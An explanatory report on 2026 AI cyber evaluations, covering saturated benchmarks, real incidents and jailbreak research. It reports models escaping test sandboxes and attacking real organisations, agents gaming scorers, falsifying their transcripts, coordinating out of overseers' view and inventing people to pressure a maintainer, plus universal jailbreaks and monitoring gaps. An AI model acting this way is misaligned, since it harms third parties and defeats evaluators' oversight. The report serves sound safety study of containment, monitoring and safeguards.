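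AISI's July estimate did not settle whether open-weight models could match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported in December that one open-weight model had matched it. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its parameters in November, four to five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5. The two models performed about equally well on three new ranges with stronger security than the old ones. AISI concluded that the gap between open-weight and closed models had broadly held.

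A steady lag of a few months can still mean a large gap in ability. If cyber horizons double every 4.7 months, the leader's horizon is 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as that of a model four to seven months behind. If progress speeds up, the same lag means a larger gap.

### When models exhaust the test

A test is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it. The logistic curve then becomes hard to fit, because there are too few failures to locate the task length at which a model stops succeeding. AISI's narrow suite has only six tasks that take an expert more than eight hours, and the longest takes 12. Even with the small token budget, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt and GPT-5.5 solved five. These results can show that Mythos Preview's horizon is long, but a curve that falls steeply just beyond 12 hours may fit the data about as well as one that falls slowly over several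 days.

Six tasks are also a small sample. If they were a random selection of long hacking tasks, a model that solved all six could still have a true success rate as low as 61%. Adding harder tasks of the same length could sharply lower the estimate.

METR had the same problem with software. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, the interval for Opus 4.6 already included 24 hours, so the test could not show whether the prediction had come true. Since May, METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

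The statistical method also affects the trend more when models solve nearly every task in a test. METR (2026) corrected a mistake in regularisation, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less, so progress looked slower although the models' performance had not changed. A test that is too easy can also make progress look slower, because two models that solve every task get the same score even if one is far better.

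An aggregate score has the same problem. CAISI's formula sets no upper limit on the score of a model that solves every task, because a higher estimate of the model's ability always fits the results better. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect result on ExploitBench, so its score would have no upper limit if CAISI used that test alone. CAISI can extend the scale by adding harder tests, as long as some models take both the old and the new ones. But if the new tests require different skills, a higher score may no longer mean more of the same ability.

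Evaluators need longer tasks, which are expensive to prepare. If four experts attempt a 40-hour task, they spend 160 hours on it before anyone has tested a model. Evaluators can save money by estimating how long experts would take, but then the measurements are least reliable for the longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

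AISI's newer ranges are again hard enough to measure some further improvement, since neither Mythos 5 nor Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the hardest one. But there are still too few of these ranges to estimate a new doubling time, and AISI's published trend still depends on the older, shorter tasks. The results therefore establish the minimum ability of the strongest models of late 2026 better than how fast that ability is growing.

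## How can dangerous capabilities be tested safely?

A test needs realistic conditions and few safeguards to bring out everything a model can do, so evaluators switch off the safety classifiers, give the model hacking tools and tell it to break into something. These choices also make the test dangerous, because the model may attack any real computer it can reach.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that models had attacked real organisations or people during cyber tests. In all three cases, the models ran without protections that public versions have. OpenAI's agents reached the internet by breaking out of their isolated test environment, while Anthropic and its testing partner had left a connection open by mistake and AISI had allowed access on purpose.

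### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, the exploit-development benchmark, on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model of similar size. The agents had no direct internet access, and OpenAI meant to keep them separate from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got around both restrictions, set up a shared message board and broke into the AI hosting site Hugging Face.

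OpenAI let two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the message board between July 8 and July 13. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. In a summary of the same investigation, Greenblatt (2026) attributes about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol and most of the rest to the research model.

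The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and collected login details. According to OpenAI (2026), they also got into four accounts on other services and gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's customer data was not affected. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced its credentials and found no sign that anyone had altered public models or datasets.

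AISI's older ranges have no defenders, but Hugging Face had a security team, which detected the intrusion and stopped it. The incident is therefore evidence that AI agents can break into a defended company. It is weaker evidence about what one criminal with one agent could do, because hundreds of agents were sharing their discoveries. They were also far from stealthy, taking about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, according to a Hugging Face forensic analysis cited by The Decoder.

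### Anthropic's review of its old tests

Anthropic began searching its own records on July 23, two days after OpenAI's first disclosure. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents across six of them. All three involved capture-the-flag tasks from Irregular. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left access open.

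Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target and reached a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, where it was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model then entered that company's infrastructure. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

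The review had missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident among them. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including records of training and of tests unrelated to hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search found no other case as severe.

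Six runs out of 141,006 is about 0.004%, but this is not a rate of misconduct, because a model in a properly sealed test could not have attacked anything real, however it behaved.

### AISI's test with open internet access

AISI compared two cyber ranges in 122 runs with seven models, and gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, all between July 25 and July 28. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to press a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused.

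AISI found no resulting harm, but it noted that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were vigilant. One member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it only inside a secure environment.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes 17 of the actions to Mythos 5, in nine of its 43 runs, and the other two to GPT-5.6 Sol, in one of its 35 runs. These figures suggest a large difference between the models but do not measure it well, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it left behind.

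### How long did the evaluators take to notice?

| Incident | Began | Discovered by the evaluator | Delay | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | July 11 | July 19 | 8 days | A security alert at OpenAI |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | April, for the earliest | July 24 | About 3 months at most | The review of old transcripts |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | About 7 months | Collecting transcripts to share with METR |
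| AISI's incident | July 25 | July 28 | 3 days | An alert about unusual data transfers |

OpenAI had several chances to notice sooner. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent use a message board and reach the internet during training, but the people who handled a related security incident in July did not know how significant this was. A monitoring tool also raised an alert on June 27. On-call staff traced it to agents using a message board and decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on July 20, after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack.

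The two organisations that Anthropic could reach about its first three incidents had not noticed the intrusions. AISI responded fastest, shutting down the affected runs within an hour of the alert. But the alert came from its general security monitoring, because AISI had no live monitoring of the evaluation.

### Faults in the tests

The three bodies made different mistakes with internet access, but none of their tests had live monitoring designed to catch an agent leaving its task. OpenAI already used automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but had not applied them to these evaluations. It says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

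Some of ExploitGym's tasks were also impossible. Its creators had not intended this, but it can be hard to tell whether a flaw is exploitable. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. METR likewise found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had an impossible task.

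At AISI, a mistake in the instructions led some agents to conclude that no legitimate solution existed. The mistake can't fully explain the agents' misbehavior, because they also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

The limits of the exercises were unclear too. Anthropic's prompts did not state which systems Claude could attack, and AISI had not told its agents to leave outsiders alone. Anthropic thinks a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet in its incidents. Such a statement may not restrain every model, since some broke explicit rules in AISI's separate study of cheating.

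The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that Anthropic's incidents were a problem in the supply of evaluations, not four separate failures by models. This explains well how the models got onto the internet, since one partner had built all four tests, but it doesn't explain what they did there. Mythos 5 also attempted a supply-chain attack in AISI's test, which was set up by a different organisation that never told the model that it was offline.

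### Faults in the models' conduct

Anthropic changed its mind about how much its models were to blame. In July, it called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", because Claude had repeatedly written that the targets were part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written. It now blames two faults in the models: biased reasoning, in which they dismiss evidence that a target is real, and recklessness in pursuit of a task.

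The change rests partly on an experiment in which the researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 responded better to a different edit, attacking much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

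AISI reached a similar view of its own incident. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often gave invalid reasons for treating people as simulated. It also attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

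OpenAI lists four faults in its models' behaviour: cheating, persistence at tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and adopting goals from other agents. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent wrote "GO" on the message board. Some other agents left the board after describing the activity as unethical, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

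OpenAI first said that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to get the test solutions, but METR found that most did so to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. They had already found a way to produce the expected answers but thought the scorer would also check their method. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

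The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own work. METR found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, all of them small and easy to spot. It saw no agent succeed in changing the original source of the transcripts. Even so, evaluators who rely on transcripts to detect cheating now have to protect them from the model under test.

The outside review had limits. METR and Redwood had six days on OpenAI's premises, and there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI set the period under review and could remove non-public information, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where its report notes otherwise. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. The review covered the behaviour of the agents under review, not the safeguards or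 the planned repairs, so it does not confirm OpenAI's claim that its monitors would have caught the attack.

There is less outside evidence about the other incidents. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR to investigate its four incidents, initially for eight weeks, but no findings appear to be public yet. AISI said in its incident report that it intended to work with METR on an independent review. The two published studies of Mythos 5's conduct in AISI's test come from AISI, which ran the test, and Anthropic, which made the model.

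### What the evaluators changed

OpenAI stopped its ExploitGym runs, locked away the research model and paused some of its training. In August it was still holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. It is also separating risky work more strictly from the internet and using its own models to test that separation with simulated attacks.

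Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day its review began. It has since added monitors that can block an agent's actions and set security requirements for partners that test unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Its pre-release tests now include a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution, to see whether a model stops.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On October 1, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that the institute could resume most evaluation activity after a first phase of work supported by the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber defence agency. AISI had promised three changes. Evaluators must now justify giving a model internet access, which used to be the default in cyber tests. Live monitoring can flag or block actions outside the task. AISI also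 reviewed its test design, and had promised to check that each task is correctly specified and can be solved by the intended route.

Outside investigators are also getting more access. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reported in October that METR researchers could use Anthropic's internal systems for safety reviews with the same level of access as employees. It became clear over the summer that outsiders mostly saw what the developer chose to show them, and this access could help with that problem.

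### What do tighter tests cost?

Sealing a test off from the internet makes it less realistic. Evaluators can supply the most useful tools in advance, but they can't predict everything a model might look for online, so the test may underestimate what the model could do. AISI hopes that selective controls will preserve most of the realism.

This matters most for the inability argument, because a model that fails a sealed test might have succeeded with internet access. Tests still produce clear results for the strongest models after the reforms. In December, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest range AISI had built.

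Live monitoring does not affect a test's accuracy unless the monitor interrupts a run, which leaves that run without a clear result. Suppose a monitor stops 10 of 100 runs and the model succeeds in 40 of the others. The model's success rate without the monitor could have been anywhere from 40% to 50%. This small loss of precision is worth accepting to prevent an attack on a third party, provided that evaluators report the interrupted runs separately.

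Monitoring is also less dependable when it relies on the model's own explanation. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it relied on the model's argument that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's live blocking monitors, however, caught this behaviour reliably.

Clear rules and solvable tasks make a test both safer and more accurate. But when evaluators ask a model to find an unknown flaw in real software, they can't guarantee that the task is solvable, so the model has to give up if it can't find one. OpenAI now rewards its models in training for stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible. This could lower their scores on hard tasks if it makes them give up too early.

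Better-behaved models would reduce the need for some restrictions. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Both newer models did so only after writing that the environment was simulated, which was true here, so the figures may not apply to real systems. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence anyway, because models also claim that real environments are simulated. Newer models do not always behave better, as AISI found with GPT-6 Astra.

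For this reason, AISI (2026) holds that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. This gets harder as models improve at hacking, because the skills being tested are those a model would need to escape. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee containment with current systems, and that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents. Earlier, in March 2026, AISI introduced SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of sealed test environments. Evaluators can use such results to decide how much isolation a model needs before a harder test, but a model that fails to escape on the benchmark might still find a flaw in the next environment.

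## What does a jailbreak show about a model's capabilities?

Evaluators who work with a developer can often test a model with its safeguards switched off, but everyone else has to get past them, usually with a jailbreak. A jailbreak mainly shows how hard it is for an unauthorised person to use a model's abilities. It is evidence of the abilities themselves only if someone checks that the jailbroken model's work succeeds.

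Suppose a jailbroken chatbot writes an exploit for a flaw in a photo viewer. Even if the code doesn't work, the response shows that the safeguards failed and that the model will attempt the task. To show that the model can also write a working exploit, a tester has to run the code and confirm that it takes over the viewer.

| After the jailbreak | Evidence about safeguards | Evidence about capability |
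|---|---|---|
| The model still refuses | They held against this attack | None |
| The model answers, but nobody checks the answer | They failed | Very little |
| The model does the task, and a test confirms it | They failed | The model can do at least this |
| The model tries and fails | They failed | Unclear, because the jailbreak may have made the model worse |

### The jailbreak tax

A jailbroken model has to handle the jailbreak as well as the task, so it may perform worse. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) was the first to measure this loss systematically. Instructions for a bomb are hard to grade, and outsiders rarely have an unprotected version of a model for comparison, so the researchers made models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 to refuse questions about mathematics or biology. For Claude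 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school mathematics problems to mention things like bombs, which triggered the model's existing refusals. They also wrote versions about unicorns and magic potions, and kept only the problems that the model could solve in that form, so that strange wording alone would not explain a wrong answer.

They then tried eight jailbreaks and calculated:

jailbreak tax = (B − J) / B

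Here B is the share of questions the unrestricted model gets right, and J is the share the jailbroken model gets right among the questions it answers. If the unrestricted model gets 90% right and the jailbroken model gets 60%, the tax is one-third. J excludes refusals, so the tax measures answer quality separately from how often the jailbreak works.

The jailbreak tax, or the accuracy a model loses when jailbroken, varied widely. On school mathematics, one jailbreak reduced Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy by 91%, which would leave it solving about 8% of the problems instead of 94%. Other jailbreaks caused almost no loss, so the refusal training had not destroyed the ability. Jailbreaks that worked more often did not consistently reduce accuracy more or less than others. Some got answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku more than 99% of the time, yet jailbreaks cut that model's accuracy by up to 26%, a loss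 that a test of compliance alone would have missed.

Larger Llama models lost about as much performance when jailbroken as smaller ones, which suggested that the jailbreak tax might continue to give some protection as models improved. A year later, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found otherwise for newer models. The Anthropic researchers tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using harmless multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced people who had attacked real safeguards. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best score, as a determined attacker might.

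The table gives the average percentage of correct answers across the 28 jailbreaks for the weakest model and for the strongest model at its maximum reasoning effort.

| Question set | Haiku 4.5, normal | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6, normal | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 64.6 | 39.1 | 92.4 | 87.3 |
| Biology knowledge | 82.2 | 55.1 | 89.9 | 87.8 |
| Virology, text questions only | 47.9 | 32.7 | 71.9 | 67.4 |
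| Laboratory protocols | 53.7 | 37.5 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| DNA cloning problems | 57.6 | 39.7 | 97.0 | 73.2 |

On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal score and Opus 4.6 lost 7.7%. Most of Opus 4.6's loss came from the cloning problems, and it lost only about 3.5% on the other four sets. Zhu and colleagues found that scores tended to fall more on questions requiring more reasoning, though five question sets are too few to establish a pattern.

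The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Llama models differed in size but belonged to one generation, whereas the stronger Claude models could understand some jailbreaks that confused Haiku 4.5. The newer study is the better guide to current models, although it covers models from only one company.

The average loss of 7.7% may still overstate the protection, because most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer get past Anthropic's classifiers. The most effective one was an automated attack that AISI published in February 2026. It got 92–100% of 25 harmful biology requests past the classifiers, depending on the model, and Opus 4.6 lost only about 2% of its score on the harmless questions under this attack. A developer planning for a skilled attacker should therefore assume a loss on such tasks closer to 2% than to 7.7%.

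### Jailbroken agents

There is less evidence about agents, which have to work over many steps. Nikolić and colleagues mention that results on an earlier benchmark, AgentHarm, showed little loss, but it used only one jailbreak. Zhu and colleagues ran a preliminary test in which a version of Opus 4.6 that rarely refuses did 30 open-ended biology tasks with tools. Without a jailbreak, it scored 58.6%. Nine jailbreaks reduced that score by 40% on average, to about 35%, compared with losses of 8–15% for the same model on the question sets. One jailbreak reduced it by only 1.7% and another by 75.6%.

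Small errors may add up over a long task. If a jailbreak made a model 2% less reliable at each of 32 steps, and the model could not retry, it would complete the whole task about half as often (0.98³² ≈ 0.52). Zhu and colleagues suggested this kind of explanation but did not test it.

The 40% figure is a poor estimate of how much ability a model would lose in a serious attack. The researchers adapted jailbreaks designed for chat, and a specialist might find one that impairs an agent's work less. But the agents did part of the work in a form that a real monitor would have caught, so an attack that avoided detection might have reduced their ability further. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on a loss of ability in a safety case unless they have measured it for the specific model, jailbreak and task.

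### Why a jailbroken score can be too low

Suppose a model solves 70% of hacking tasks with its safeguards off. A tester who can't turn them off uses a jailbreak that works on 80% of the tasks but reduces the model's success rate on those by a fifth. The tester will measure a score of about 45% (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8). The tester can't distinguish the model from a weaker one with no safeguards by that score alone.

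Claude Fable 5 passes certain blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, so a tester whose jailbreak works only some of the time may be scoring a mix of answers from two models. Time spent on the jailbreak also leaves less time for elicitation.

A score obtained through a jailbreak is a minimum for the model's capability. It is more useful as an estimate of what an outsider with the same jailbreak could do. The score can still be close to the model's actual capability. AISI reports that when it uses its own universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests, to extract prohibited information, the answers are nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

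### How do evaluators measure safeguards?

A refusal rate is a poor measure of how well safeguards would hold up against a persistent attacker. AISI measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak that elicits accurate answers. A jailbreak's breadth matters because causing serious harm usually takes more than one answer. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, contrasts a model that once says something toxic with a jailbreak that helps a user through a harmful process requiring many exchanges. Evaluators also consider how much skill the attack took, including whether the attacker could use a published jailbreak or had to invent a new one.

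In its Frontier AI Trends Report, AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart. Its experts needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the earlier one for biological misuse, using a weakness that was already public. The later one required a new jailbreak and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

This is good evidence that a developer can make jailbreaking much harder, but it doesn't show that safeguards improved that much across the industry. Basic public jailbreaks still worked on other recent systems. AISI also found that models were often much easier to jailbreak for requests outside biology. Subjects with few legitimate uses may be easier to safeguard. Cybersecurity is difficult to safeguard because defenders and attackers need much of the same help.

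More capable models are not reliably harder to jailbreak. In a public competition, general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). AISI thinks the effort developers put into their defences matters more. By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

AISI's experts developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to The Decoder. Digital Watch also reported that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-turn agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

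The evidence that GPT-5.5 is good at hacking comes from AISI's capability tests, in which the model completed an attack on a simulated company network. The jailbreak alone does not show this. Together, the results suggest that, before the update, about six hours of expert work would have been enough to get substantial hacking help from the public version. But AISI's published results do not show how often the jailbroken version would have completed the same attack.

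Its successor, GPT-5.6, had similar problems. According to Penligent, a security vendor, OpenAI's system card for the model says AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing up to the launch. Testers developed some of them within hours, but they had extensive inside access that ordinary users lack.

Expert hours measure the effort needed to find a jailbreak, but once someone publishes it, other people may need only minutes to use it. The developer of a closed model can fix the weakness and ban accounts, so the time it takes to notice and repair a jailbreak also matters. A single search is also a small sample, since another team might have taken two hours or 20 to break the same system.

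### Models that need no jailbreak

Some models have so few effective safeguards that a capability test shows what an ordinary user can get from them. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack a simulated network. The American models in the comparison scored higher, but the evaluators had switched off those models' safeguards. A criminal would have had to jailbreak them first, and might have found the weaker Kimi K3 more useful.

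Open-weight models are a similar case, because users can train the refusals away. They also run the model on private computers, where the developer cannot monitor requests, ban users or require a classifier. AISI found that safeguards hardly affected its tests of recent open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got around these refusals with little effort.

A jailbreak of such a model therefore shows little that is new. It also makes little sense to measure how many hours an expert needs to find one if an attacker can remove the safeguards instead.

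### Removing the ability itself

Developers can also try to keep a model from learning a dangerous skill by filtering its training data. If this works, a jailbreak can't draw out the skill because the model never learned it. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons before training models at Anthropic. This reduced the models' margin over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge by 33%, while preserving useful abilities. For example, if guessing would score 25%, a fall from 55% to 45% would be a loss of this size.

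That same month, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study by the University of Oxford, EleutherAI and AISI, reported promising results from filtering for open-weight language models. Stephen Casper of AISI, a co-author, told the University of Oxford (2025) that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". But the study also found that filtered models could use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. Filtering is therefore weaker protection for an agent with internet access than for a model that has to answer from memory.

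Moonshot AI applied the idea to hacking in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the model's training so that its open release would not extend what freely available models can do. The model's scores come from Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
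|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the cyberattack material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. It also kept the released model below DeepSeek's, so by this test Moonshot did not raise the maximum capability of open-weight models. But the released model still had about five-sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3.

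One reason may be that Moonshot started too late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with more training, so it probably kept whatever Kimi K3 had already learned about hacking. General programming skill is another likely reason. A model that understands complicated software well enough to repair it has much of the skill needed to attack it, and a developer can't filter out all of that skill without ruining the product.

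Biology may be better suited to filtering because developers can more easily identify the data on particular viruses. In October 2026, AISI and its partners published *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that learn patterns in the amino acid sequences that make up proteins. The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in their training data. They tested whether the models could fill in missing parts of a protein, predict the effects of mutations, and predict which parts of a protein touch.

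Filtering made the models worse with viral proteins and hardly affected them with others. The effect grew with model size. When predicting mutations in viral proteins, the filtered models improved only 36% as much from the smallest model to the largest as the unfiltered models did, compared with 99% as much for other proteins. Most of the loss came from a single family of viruses, and for several other families the researchers could not be confident that filtering had any effect on this task.

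The protection was also cheap to undo. Further training on the missing proteins restored the lost performance on the first two tasks, using less than 0.5% as much data as the original training. This took less than $80 of computing, even for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models, but the study can't show at what size. These figures exclude the cost of finding and preparing the data, which is low for proteins because most of the data is public.

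Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that someone with suitable data could reverse the filtering in the *Deep Ignorance* language model for less than $100. Casper's description of that model was therefore too optimistic, at least where an attacker has the data and knows how to train a model. Scale AI and its research partners found that harmful knowledge may survive filtering inside a biological model and be recoverable.

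These results measure skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm, and nobody can reliably infer one from the other. They do support restricting access to dangerous data, because when the researchers left out some virus families, the models did not easily make up for the gap by learning from other families. Filtering could therefore remain effective for longer if an attacker could not get the missing data, which would require controls on the data as well as on the model.

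### Capability alone, or capability and safeguards together?

Some people would decide whether to release a model by its capability alone, because every safeguard can fail. AISI's record supports that premise, and jailbreaks are only one way for safeguards to fail. Someone could also steal the model, or an equally capable open-weight one could appear a few months later. With a rule based on capability, the developer also wouldn't have to predict which attacks people will invent.

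The alternative is to judge capability and safeguards together. If any possible jailbreak ruled out a release, no highly capable model could be released, and defenders would lose the help of models that most criminals could not easily misuse. Safeguards also delay misuse even if they don't prevent it. AISI argues that strong protection on the leading models can create an "adaptation buffer", time for defenders to prepare before criminals get cheap access to the same ability.

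The better rule depends on how much harm a few successful attackers could do. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model and its safeguards stop 99% of them. If they are all planning ordinary fraud, the safeguards prevent most of the harm. If they are trying to start a pandemic, the remaining ten may be far too many, unless they lack the materials or laboratory skills.

For most cyber risks from closed models, it makes more sense to judge a model's capabilities and safeguards together, because attacks vary in size and defenders can use the extra time safeguards give them to fix flaws. But the developer has to show that the safeguards on the model it is releasing can stop persistent attempts at the kind of misuse it is worried about, and a long list of refused requests is not enough to show this. The developer should also assume that a jailbroken model keeps nearly all its ability unless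 tests show otherwise.

The decision to release an open-weight model should depend almost entirely on its capabilities, because users can remove most safeguards and the developer can't withdraw the model. Filtering can justify a release only if the filtered model is still weak after evaluators have tried to restore the missing ability. Moonshot's published scores don't include such a test, and even without one, the released model scored 81%, which is far from weak.

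## How do governments use these tests for national security?

Governments use these tests to learn whether releasing a model would help their enemies, what their own agencies and infrastructure must defend against, and how capable rival countries' models are. Evaluators judge a release by comparing the model with what hostile states and criminals can already get, including open-weight models. An agency can prepare its defences by running the model against its own networks. Evaluators usually wait until a rival country's model is public and then give it the same tests as domestic models, as AISI and CAISI did with Kimi K3.

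*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) gives an example of test results that defenders can use. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that, over 18 months, the best public models had gone from almost no progress on a simulated company network to completing more than half of the attack, at about £65 per full attempt. The attacks were fairly easy to detect, so good monitoring was still worth paying for.

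Woodward and Rogoyski add that AI does not yet let attackers break into well-maintained systems, because the campaigns seen so far relied on unpatched software, default passwords and exposed services. This describes known attacks fairly but is a poor guide to future ones, since GPT-6 Astra found and used flaws for which no patch existed in OpenAI's tests.

### AISI and CAISI

The UK government set up AISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Developers choose whether to give it a model before release. Even so, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a briefing from the law firm Skadden (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), describes the UK government's role in testing as more institutionalised than the US government's.

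In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the American AI Safety Institute as CAISI. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its mandate, set out on the NIST page of that name, is to make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and assess rival countries' systems, including whether they contain backdoors.

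The same mandate directs CAISI to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Because CAISI both promotes American AI and evaluates competing models, it has some reason to grade those models harshly. It reduced that worry by choosing its tests for DeepSeek V4 Pro before seeing the results and by working with AISI on Kimi K3.

In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI to share unreleased models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to allow government safety checks* (2026). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first.

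| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| **Access before release** | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| **What it publishes** | Scores, trends, methods, and reports on incidents in its own tests | Assessments of Chinese models, research on methods, and guidance for evaluators |
| **What it withholds** | Most of its tasks and, in some reports, the names of the models | Some of its tasks, and results from unreleased American models |

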